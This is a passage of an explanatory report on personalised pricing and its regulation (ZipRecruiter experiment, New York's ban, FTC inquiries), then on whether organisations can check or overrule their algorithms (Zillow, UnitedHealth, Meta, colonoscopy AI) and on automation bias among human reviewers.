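|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $10 for both (Sam doesn't buy) | $8 | $0 | $0 |
| $5 | $9 and $4 | $9 | $1 | $1 |
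| $7 | $7 for both | $10 | $3 | $0 |
| $7 | $10 and $7 | $13 | $0 | $0 |
| $7 | $9 and $6 | $11 | $1 | $1 |

Under a common price, Sam can't buy if he would pay less than $6, because the shop makes the same $8 profit from two sales at $6 as from one sale at $10. Personal prices can then let him buy. If he would pay more than $6, he can already buy, and personal prices mostly let the shop charge Ruth more. The number of customers matters too. If the shop had two customers like Sam who would each pay $5, it would charge everyone $5, and personal prices could then raise Ruth's price by up to $5.

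*Personalised Pricing* (2025) states more generally that charging different prices can increase total welfare only if it significantly increases sales by reaching people the seller did not serve before. Even then, the customers who care least about price often pay more.

The shop's uncertainty also protects customers. A shop that knew exactly what Ruth and Sam would pay would charge them $10 and $5, and neither would gain. But if it thinks Ruth's limit is equally likely to be $9 or $10, a price of $10 earns $4 on average and a price of $9 earns a certain $7, so it charges $9 and Ruth keeps $1. The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that real shops often leave such a cushion, so personalised pricing works mainly as a discount for price-sensitive customers, who often have lower incomes. But customers can still lose overall. In the last row of the table, where each customer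 has a $1 cushion, Sam gains but Ruth loses $2, and together they are worse off.

Better data will tend to narrow the gap between what customers pay and the most they would be willing to pay. Competition can protect customers even when a seller's data is accurate, because they can buy elsewhere, but it protects them less if rivals' software has learned to keep prices high.

Personal prices can also do harm without changing how much a shop sells. Suppose headphones cost a shop $40, and at price p it can sell 120 − p pairs to professionals and 80 − p to students. The best common price for the shop is $70, at which 50 professionals and 10 students buy. With separate prices of $80 and $60, 40 professionals and 20 students buy. The shop still sells 60 pairs, but its profit rises from $1,800 to $2,000 while consumer surplus falls from $1,300 to $1,000. Ten pairs now go to students who value them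 at less than $70 instead of professionals who value them at more than $70. The economist Arthur Pigou published this result in 1920 for straight-line demand curves like these, and *Good Data and Bad Data* (2025) generalises it. The result holds when some customers in every group already buy at the common price.

### What happened when ZipRecruiter personalised its price

Dubé and Misra measured these effects at ZipRecruiter, an American company that charges employers a monthly fee to help them find job candidates. In September 2015, the company offered each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten randomly assigned prices between $19 and $399. The standard price was $99. Before seeing a price, each employer answered questions about its location, the job and the benefits it offered. The researchers used these answers to estimate how each employer would respond to any price, then calculated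 the most profitable single price and the most profitable personalised prices.

| Pricing | Price | Expected revenue per prospective customer | Consumer surplus per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
| Personal prices | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Personal prices, capped at $499 | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Serving another customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so extra revenue is nearly all profit. Personalised prices increased profit by 19% but reduced consumer surplus by 25%, and customers lost about three times as much as the company gained. Yet 63% of customers would have paid less than the single price of $327. The losses fell on the minority with the highest personalised prices, many of them above $1,000.

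The employers with lower prices tended to be smaller, with about 10 staff compared with 20 for the others. Someone who gives more weight to the customers who gain least might therefore prefer personal prices. Dubé and Misra calculated two averages of customers' gains that are weighted this way, and both were higher under personal prices.

ZipRecruiter's managers insisted on the $499 cap, partly because they feared that higher prices would lose them goodwill. The cap removed most of the harm, reducing the fall in consumer surplus to 2%, and revenue was still 8% higher than with the best single price. This supports the optimists' claim that the need to keep customers restrains a firm.

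The researchers then tested their predictions on more than 5,000 new employers. Average revenue was $22.57 at a price of $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with capped personalised prices. Chance could explain the difference between the last two figures (p = 0.069), but all three are close to the model's predictions.

Whether personalised prices left customers better off depends on the baseline. Nobody in the experiment received a personal price below the original $99, so the "winners" gained only relative to a single price that ZipRecruiter never charged. A month after the first experiment, the company raised its price to $249 for everyone. Most of the increase customers faced therefore came from the company learning about demand in general, and a law against personalised pricing would not have prevented it. The customers were also businesses that had knowingly supplied the information, so the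 results may not apply to families buying groceries.

### How common personalised pricing is

Nobody knows how many sellers personalise their prices. The retail analyst Neil Saunders told Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* that the practice is not widespread among mainstream retailers but is becoming more common. He said shoppers can hardly detect it because they don't see the prices on other people's screens.

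Investigators can compare those screens, but a difference in price doesn't reveal its cause. *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (Wilkins) includes a City Council summary that cites tests of a major grocery delivery platform. The tests found price differences of up to 23% between customers, so one household could pay $4.92 for something another buys for $4. But the summary attributes the differences to pricing experiments and gives no evidence that personal data determined who paid more.

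An experiment can produce large price differences without using personal data. In ZipRecruiter's first test, one employer could see a price 21 times as high as another's by chance. To show that the grocery platform used personal data, investigators would have to find that the same kinds of shopper consistently paid more. The 23% is also a maximum, so the typical difference may be much smaller.

Ride fares are even harder to interpret because they change with demand from minute to minute. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, checked 30 routes on Uber and Lyft and found a median gap of 42.4% between the lowest and highest groups of prices for the same ride, according to *FTC probes data-driven pricing*. The customers checked prices within minutes of one another, which makes changes in demand a less likely explanation for such a wide gap but doesn't rule them out. Both companies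 say they use personal data for discounts and promotions but not for base fares.

That distinction may matter little to customers. A shop that lists a phone case at $10 and sends Sam a $3 coupon charges him $7 and others $10, just as it would if it quoted him $7 directly. Other companies' denials also depend on definitions. Target says it doesn't raise prices because of who customers are, where they live or when they shop. Yet *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes a case in which Target's app showed a television at $499 inside the store and $599 in the car park. The app may have shown $599 to everyone in the car park, but it still needed each person's location to do so.

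The US government's information is little better. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies that sell pricing services to explain their methods. Its staff reported in January 2025 that these services could draw on location, browsing history and mouse movements. But National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026) reports that the FTC now says the study "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions", because it covered consultants and not the businesses that set prices.

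### The case for disclosure

The FTC's proposed policy statement of August 2026 would let companies personalise prices if they tell customers. The agency acknowledges that Congress hasn't given it the power to ban the practice in all circumstances, according to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026). It relies instead on its existing power to stop unfair or deceptive conduct. As WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) explains, the agency thinks shoppers reasonably expect the same price as anyone else at the same place and time, so a seller that personalises the price without telling them may be deceiving them.

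A seller would have to disclose clearly that the price is personal, what it is based on and which kinds of data it uses. The FTC thinks it would probably be enough, for example, to tell customers that the seller used their past purchases through the same account to estimate what they would pay. Customers could then correct a mistake, avoid the personal price or stop supplying data. The FTC also argues that collecting or using personal data for pricing without disclosure or consent can itself break the law.

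The main attraction of disclosure is that it still allows the low prices that bring in customers like Sam when he would pay only $5. It can also help Ruth. If the common price is $7 and she sees $10 with a notice, she can log out and may find the lower price. But this works only while people like Sam also shop without logging in. If most of the people who log out would pay $10, the shop will learn this and charge logged-out visitors $10 as well.

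In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019) found that customers who can choose what to reveal about themselves can be better off than with either fully personalised prices or none. In a competitive market, a choice between revealing everything and revealing nothing can be enough, because customers can use their data to make sellers compete for them. Customers facing a monopolist need the option of revealing only some of their information.

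Suppose two customers would pay $6 and $5 for the phone case. If each proves their exact limit, the shop charges them that amount. If they can prove only that they would pay no more than $6, the shop charges both $5, because two sales at $5 make a total profit of $6, while one sale at $6 makes $4. The customer who would have paid $6 then saves $1. People would learn about the use of their data from the FTC's notices, but they wouldn't gain this kind of control over what they reveal.

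### The case for prohibition

Supporters of a ban argue that a notice is not enough when customers can't see what others pay or have no other seller to turn to. They also object to using people's personal data against them, regardless of the effect on average prices. The Indian Express's *What is surveillance pricing* reports their argument that personalised prices make it hard to compare offers and judge whether a deal is fair.

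On 12 November 2026, New York's City Council voted 44–5 to ban personalised prices. The bill covers any price that an algorithm sets wholly or partly from personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing. It would apply online and in shops, to any business that deals with customers in the city. It would also stop businesses from collecting or sharing personal data for this purpose.

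The bill allows several kinds of discount, which Fox Rothschild's *NYC Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) sets out:

- Loyalty and membership schemes can offer discounts to all their members in a local market, and can give bigger ones to people who have bought more.
- Businesses can offer discounts to groups such as veterans, if customers identify themselves. A business can't infer that someone belongs to a group.
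- A business can base a discount on what a customer has bought from it before. Online marketplaces have a narrower version of this exemption.

The business must disclose the conditions and offer the discount to everyone who meets them. It can't combine purchase history with other personal data, apart from membership of the scheme. A supermarket could therefore send a coupon to everyone who bought coffee last month, but it couldn't limit the coupon to those who had also looked at a rival's coffee online. Separate exemptions cover insurance and creditworthiness, and ride apps can still use location to calculate the length of a trip or measure demand.

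These exemptions would preserve many of the discounts that help people with less to spend, but they also leave a way around the ban. Purchase history can reveal a lot about what someone would pay. A shop could set a high list price and discount it for customers whose past purchases suggest they would otherwise leave. The requirement to disclose the conditions limits this, because other customers can learn how to qualify.

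The ban would also stop some useful discounts. Uber told the Council that restaurants on its delivery app use customers' searches and shopping behaviour to choose who gets a discount, and that limits on this could hurt small restaurants with little money for marketing. A new restaurant has no purchase history to help it find customers.

Limiting the data that sellers use doesn't reliably help customers. When Dubé and Misra simulated personal prices based on only some of ZipRecruiter's information, customers were sometimes worse off than when the company used all of it, though every version left them worse off than the most profitable single price. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (2025) models a rule meant to prevent discrimination between groups by barring a seller from using certain information. Customers who value the product moderately gain, but the seller still charges those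 who value it most the full amount they would pay, and those who value it least go without.

The city could fine a business up to $1,000 for each affected customer or sale. If a shop makes an extra $3 by charging Ruth a personal price, a $1,000 fine would make the practice unprofitable once the chance of a penalty exceeds 0.3%. Violations are hard to find, so the bill would let customers ask which personal data affected their price and let the city demand a company's pricing records.

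The bill may not survive a legal challenge. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026) notes that a federal court has blocked New York's law against rent-setting software, covered in the previous section, because the court treated pricing recommendations as commercial speech. The law firm thinks parts of the city's ban are vulnerable to the same argument.

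New York State's legislature passed its own ban in June 2026, according to *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (Campbell, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had still not signed it as of 24 November. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had said he would sign the city's bill, which becomes law automatically if he does nothing for 30 days and takes effect a year later. On 2 December, *Dynamic Pricing Laws Raise Stakes For Retailers' Data Use* (Tagvoryan, Reilly and Topper, 2026) still described the city's bill only as approved by the Council.

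Other places have moved faster to regulate personalised pricing. In September 2026, Seattle became the first American city to act. New Jersey's governor signed a ban aimed at groceries on 23 July, according to ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026). Maryland and Connecticut have also passed laws on the practice, and New York State already requires sellers to disclose it.

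### What the FTC's inquiry could settle

On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices. They are Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. Several have denied personalising their prices. Delta, for example, said it has never used, tested or planned fares that target individuals using their personal data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others* (2026).

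The companies have 45 days to answer, so replies are due in mid-December at the earliest. The questions, most of which go back to January 2023, also cover the pay of drivers and couriers. The FTC's definition of pricing includes coupons, promotions and loyalty offers, so a company can't answer only for its list prices. The replies should show whether these nine companies personalise what customers pay, and with which data, but they can't show how common the practice is among smaller sellers. National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* (2026) notes that such studies typically lead to investigations and lawsuits.

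To learn whether customers gained or lost, the FTC would also need the number of sales at each price before and after a company began personalising prices. Thereze and Vaidya (2026) show in *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* that these figures can sometimes be enough, even if nobody knows what each customer would have paid.

Suppose a company sells an app that costs nothing to supply. Its most profitable single price is $10, at which it sells 50 subscriptions. It then personalises its prices and sells 60 subscriptions at $6 to one group and 20 at $12 to another. At most 23 of the original 50 buyers can be in the $12 group. If there were 24, a single price of $6 would have sold at least 84 subscriptions, to those 24 and the 60 in the other group, and earned at least $504, which is more than the $500 earned at $10. So at least 27 of the original buyers now save $4 each, or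 $108 in total, while at most 23 lose up to $2 each, or $46 in total. Customers as a group gain at least $62.

The method assumes that the seller has no competitors, sets the most profitable prices and faces the same demand before and after the change. Airlines and delivery apps fit those assumptions poorly, and with many sets of figures customers could be either better or worse off. Even so, the method would let the FTC identify the clear cases and concentrate on the rest.

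If the records show that personal prices mostly brought in people who would otherwise have gone without, a ban would harm those people, and disclosure would be the better rule. If sales barely changed while the customers with the fewest alternatives paid more, a ban would do customers little harm. If the companies' denials turn out to be true, neither rule would do much to lower these nine companies' prices.

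## Can organisations still overrule or leave the systems they use?

In the best-documented cases, organisations rarely lost all three of the abilities to check, overrule and replace their algorithms, although people who see dependence as the greater danger expect such losses. More often, the people who could see a problem had no power to fix it, or fixing it would have cost more than managers were willing to pay.

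### Zillow and the houses it overpaid for

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018. Its service, Zillow Offers, made homeowners a cash offer, renovated the houses it bought and resold them. The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), which investors filed after the business failed, describes how Zillow set prices. It usually started from the Zestimate, its automated estimate of a home's value. Pricing analysts adjusted it, and other models predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change by then. If the owner was interested, Zillow inspected the house and subtracted the cost of repairs. In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as the opening offer in some markets, and by June about 900,000 homes qualified.

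Zillow wanted to earn its money from fees and to gain or lose no more than 2% on the houses. In the first quarter of 2021 it made 5.5% before interest, partly because house prices were rising quickly. This meant its offers were too low for a company that wanted to grow. It bought only 1,856 houses that quarter, although its long-term goal was 5,000 a month.

Managers responded with Project Ketchup, a plan to catch up with a larger rival, Opendoor. The complaint alleges that they added automatic increases to the prices that the algorithm and analysts had chosen. A former data scientist believed these add-ons raised offers by 7–8% on average. A former analyst said the add-on was the one figure in his spreadsheet that he couldn't change. He once priced a house at $800,000 and saw the system add $75,000. By September 2021, he said, about 90% of offers included an add-on.

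Analysts at Zillow complained, but the machine-learning team insisted that the system was working correctly. When one former analyst reviewed houses that had failed to sell, he always concluded that they would have sold at his own price. He had some reason to think so, since Zillow judged him partly on the accuracy of his valuations.

Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. The business lost $539 million in the first nine months of the year and another $342 million in the last quarter, according to Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Comes Off The Ropes Swinging With Solid Q4 IMT Performance* (2022).

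The two sides disagree about the cause. Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, while the investors blame the add-ons. In its *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2026), Zillow describes the add-ons as manual adjustments to keep up with a volatile market, and maintains that its models improved, but not enough to make the business viable.

A rough calculation suggests that both explanations are partly right. Before it closed the business, Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 houses for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024). An add-on of 7–8% would be about $30,000 on such a house, and the write-down was about $31,000 for each house bought that quarter. But some increase was justified, because if Zillow was making 5.5% when it wanted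 at most 2%, its offers had been at least 3.5% too low. The add-ons therefore probably don't explain the whole loss.

Zillow's main public check on its prices left out the houses it bought. In early 2021 its chief analytics officer said that when owners rejected an offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price was within 1% of the offer. But owners are most likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose a model values three similar houses at $400,000 each, when they are worth $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000. The model is right on average, but if the first two owners accept and the third refuses, the buyer overpays by an average of $10,000 per house.

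If the allegations are true, Zillow's analysts could still check prices but could no longer overrule them. Their managers still could, and they used that power to raise offers. A purchasing target seems to have done more damage than too much trust in the algorithm, so Zillow is a poor example of that mistake.

Zillow could also still leave. Its website business earned $130 million before tax in the quarter when the home-buying division lost $422 million, so closing the division didn't threaten the company. Three months later, Zillow (2022) reported that it was selling the houses faster and on better terms than projected, and expected the closure to bring in cash. The closure hurt employees more, since it cut a quarter of the workforce, about 1,600 people.

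No court has yet decided whether the investors' account is correct. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026, according to *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jaeger* (2026) from WLF, a legal group that supported the appeal. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027.

### UnitedHealth and predicted lengths of care

At UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer, the dispute is about whether staff were free to disagree with the software. The company uses nH Predict, a tool belonging to naviHealth, which it bought in 2020. The tool estimates how much nursing-facility care patients with Medicare Advantage plans will need after they leave hospital. These plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people.

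InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers told clinical staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, staff had almost no room for judgement. If it applied to an average over many patients, they could keep one person for two extra days, but only by sending others home sooner.

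UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that includes naviHealth, told Becker's the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

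Patients and their families sued in November 2023. Their surviving claims concern a promise in UnitedHealth's plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs also allege that appeals overturn more than 90% of the denials that patients challenge, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The error rate across all denials could be lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if the figures are accurate, appeals were an effective outside check only for the few patients who used them.

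According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Staff may have deferred to the software, or UnitedHealth may have decided to become stricter and would have refused more claims even without these tools.

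The documents that the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce in March 2026 could help decide between these explanations. They cover the tool's design goals, the savings the company expected, the work of its internal AI review board, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended how long care should last. Evidence that managers penalised staff whose patients stayed longer than predicted would support the claim that the company had made it too risky for staff to overrule the tool. If staff often departed from the prediction without consequences, that claim would be much weaker. UnitedHealth doesn't have to hand over the source code, but the code would provide little evidence for either explanation.

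Any ruling on whether staff could overrule nH Predict is still some way off. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the same court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and said it expects the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. One of the plaintiffs' theories is that members overpaid for their plans because they didn't know about the tool. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the "filed rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, argues that the request comes too late. The case could therefore end in a ruling on premiums, or a settlement, without establishing whether staff could overrule the tool.

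### An accurate algorithm that overlooked sick patients

At another American health system, the people who used an algorithm could not see its error. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that a large hospital used to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. The software ranked patients by how much their care would probably cost, and the hospital automatically put forward the top 3% for this help.

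The score used cost as a proxy for need, which understated the needs of Black patients. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Removing this gap would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

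The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Doctors could also consider patients with lower scores, but the researchers found that this corrected only a small part of the disparity. The hospital had the records it needed to find the problem but had never compared the scores with a direct measure of health.

Replacing the proxy was fairly easy. The software's manufacturer found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers to train a version that predicted both health and cost. This reduced the number of extra illnesses among Black patients at a given score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

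The repair worked because everyone involved said they wanted to help the sickest patients. An insurer that mainly wanted to reduce spending might have been satisfied with a score that identified expensive patients.

### Meta's limit on the cost of removing scams

Meta's staff had measured the harm their advertising system was doing, and knew how much revenue it brought in. Meta uses software to choose which advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram, and other software to find advertisers who may be fraudulent. In November 2025 Reuters published *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*, a report on internal documents. In one from late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods.

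Reuters found that Meta banned advertisers only if its software put the chance of fraud at 95% or more. Meta charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold more for ads, to discourage them. If the software accurately gave each of 100 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta would ban none of them, keeping about 90 fraudsters to avoid banning about 10 honest firms. The high threshold protects Meta's revenue as well as honest advertisers.

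The documents also describe a limit on enforcement in the first half of 2025, when Meta did not let the team that vetted suspicious advertisers take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. According to the same documents, the riskiest scam advertisements earned Meta about $3.5 billion every six months. If all the lost revenue came from those advertisements, the team could have removed only about 4% of them by value before reaching the limit.

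Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements. He said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Such a fall would show that Meta can still restrain its system, although users report only the scams they notice.

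According to Reuters, Meta could check and overrule the system, but had limited how much its staff could spend on doing so. This resembles the hotel group in the earlier section, whose director couldn't stop price rises in a storm without missing a revenue target. Meta's managers could have changed the limit at any time, and they seem to have intended to give up the revenue from these advertisements gradually, since the documents included a plan to reduce it to 7.3% of the total by the end of 2025.

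### Do doctors detect less after working with AI?

Evidence of lost skill is harder to find, because few organisations test how well their staff perform without the software. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Their doctors then used it in some examinations but not others.

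*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
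| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). For every 1,000 patients, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer people. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a lack of basic training can't explain the fall.

But the study was observational and didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The doctors were also busier, since the study includes 795 examinations before the change and 1,382 after it. The last row of the table shows that even doctors who had the AI's help found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. If the AI helped at all, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had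 changed too, which could also explain part of the fall in detection without AI.

The result fits Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice, though three months is a surprisingly short time for experts' skills to fade. The doctors may instead have kept their skills but become less attentive, because they had grown used to waiting for a highlight on the screen. If so, they might recover quickly.

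Nobody seems to have run a similar test on the people who set prices for hotels or shops, so the amount of skill that companies have lost to pricing software is unknown.

### When another company controls the ranking

A publisher can't inspect or overrule the ranking that sends it readers, so it can only try to do without those readers. LittleThings, an American lifestyle site, closed in February 2018. Its chief executive said that Facebook's change to its feed that year, covered in an earlier section, had removed about 75% of the readers the site reached on Facebook without paying. This is the company's own account, and other weaknesses may have contributed to the closure, but few businesses could survive such a loss.

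Regulators have measured similar falls in traffic. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google for promoting its own shopping service in search results and demoting rival price-comparison sites. It found that traffic to certain rivals had dropped suddenly, by 85% in the United Kingdom, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France. These were among the worst cases, so they don't show what happens to a typical site.

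The average loss of search traffic is smaller but still large. Google searches sent about a third fewer readers to news sites worldwide in November 2025 than a year earlier, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat that the Reuters Institute published in early 2026. Ranking is only part of the reason, because Google had also begun to answer more questions with AI summaries at the top of the page.

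Sellers on Amazon face a similar risk. Most shoppers buy from whichever seller Amazon places behind the main purchase button, known as the Buy Box. In a 2023 lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission said nearly 98% of Amazon sales were made this way. A seller that loses this position can keep its listing, stock and good reviews and still lose almost all its sales of that product. Outsiders can rarely measure the losses after a particular change, because Amazon holds the sales data for competing sellers.

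Some organisations have tried to leave. In 2014 the German publisher Axel Springer stopped Google from showing article extracts from several of its sites, because it wanted Google to pay for them. Within two weeks, traffic from Google's search results had fallen by 40% and traffic from Google News by 80%. Axel Springer gave in and let Google use the extracts again.

By contrast, NPR, the American public radio network, lost little web traffic when it stopped posting on Twitter in April 2023. Six months later, its traffic was down only about one percentage point. Twitter had supplied less than 2% of it, and people could still find NPR on the radio, in its app and through search engines. The cosmetics company Lush left Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat in 2021, and said it was prepared to lose about £10 million in sales. It could afford this partly because it had its own shops.

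Companies can also discover that they depend on a system less than they thought. eBay used to pay search engines to show advertisements to people who had searched for its name. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports that when eBay stopped, about 99.5% of the lost clicks reached it through the unpaid results instead. In its reports, eBay had credited the advertisements with bringing in customers who would have come anyway.

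### How to measure dependence before a failure

An organisation can test whether it can still check its software by comparing the results with a measure the software doesn't optimise. Years earlier, the American hospital could have compared patients' scores with their illnesses. A company that buys houses should track the resale prices of its purchases, and a hotel should watch its number of guests as well as its revenue. Managers can also insert a few deliberate errors and count how many their staff catch, as long as they correct the rest before anyone is harmed.

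How often staff overrule the software is harder to interpret. Landlords' acceptance rates became a central dispute in the RealPage case, but even an undisputed rate would not show whether staff reject the recommendations that are wrong. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a team that rejects those 50 has the same acceptance rate as a team that rejects 50 sound ones.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
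| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 | 3 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 10 | 47 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Mistakes that remain | 20 | 94 |

Team A is a useful check on the software. Team B makes more mistakes than the 50 it would have made by accepting everything. To tell the teams apart, a manager needs an independent review of a random sample of decisions, including those that staff accepted. Reviewing only complaints or appeals would miss most of the errors that nobody noticed.

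Staff may also spot an error but be unable to act on it, so an organisation can record the time between the first serious warning and a change to the system. Former Zillow employees say staff were raising concerns about overpayment by May 2021, about six months before the company closed the business. Records of pay and promotion can show whether staff are penalised for disagreeing with the software, which is why the UnitedHealth plaintiffs asked for them.

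Testing for lost skill requires more data than one employee can quickly supply. By the formula given earlier for comparing two feeds, reliably detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 830 examinations without AI in each period. A doctor who did 20 of these a month would need about three and a half years to complete one period. A hospital would have to pool results from many doctors and start before it introduced the AI, because it couldn't measure their original performance afterwards. It should also choose at random which patients the doctors examine without AI, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the patients for a change in skill.

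The most direct test of whether an organisation can replace a system is to switch it off for a while in a few places, as eBay did with its advertisements. A hotel group could let managers set the rates at a random tenth of its hotels for a month and compare the profits. (A later section covers firms that rely on a supplier's language model, which can be harder to switch off.)

A publisher can work out how long it would survive a loss of search traffic, which it can't safely test by removing itself from search results. For example, a publisher might earn $100,000 a month, spend $90,000 and get 60% of its revenue from readers who arrive through one search engine. If a ranking change halves that traffic, its revenue falls by $30,000 and it loses $20,000 a month. With savings of $240,000, it can last a year. If it would need 18 months to find other readers, it already depends on the search engine,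 even while its traffic is growing.

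## Which safeguards reduce over-reliance on automated decisions?

The usual safeguard against a bad automated decision is a person who reviews it. For example, when a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, a loan officer confirms or changes the recommendation. Automation bias weakens this safeguard because it can lead the reviewer to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem that the software didn't flag (an error of omission).

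Reviewers can also spoil good decisions. Suppose the software makes the right yes-or-no decision with probability a, and the reviewer overrules a wrong decision with probability d and a right one with probability f. Review improves accuracy only if:

(1 − a) × d > a × f

If the software is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who overrules 2% of its good decisions has to catch more than 38% of the bad ones to reduce the total number of mistakes. If it is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer adds more mistakes than they remove, even if they catch every bad decision. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but a bank may accept several small ones to avoid a disaster.

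### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Reviewers can lose their independence without becoming less accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants made 20 decisions with help from AI. Those who received recommendations changed how much evidence they required as they went along, while those who received none kept demanding strong evidence.

Suppose a loan officer sees 200 applicants, half of whom would default. Working cautiously, he refuses 69 of the 100 who would default and 7 of the 100 who would repay. After months with software that recommends many refusals, he refuses 93 of those who would default and 31 of those who would repay. He makes 38 mistakes either way, so his accuracy is still 81%, but he now refuses more than four times as many applicants who would repay. A bank that tracked only accuracy would miss the change.

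The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A company that lets staff accept a recommendation with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it should therefore expect them to accept too many wrong ones.

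Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
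|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap may exist because correct suggestions helped, but wrong advice can also do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes another simulation in which 223 health professionals did significantly worse with wrong advice than at baseline.

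Experience seems to reduce over-reliance, though not eliminate it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that radiology residents with more training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of those with less. The study included only 20 residents, who read written cases instead of images.

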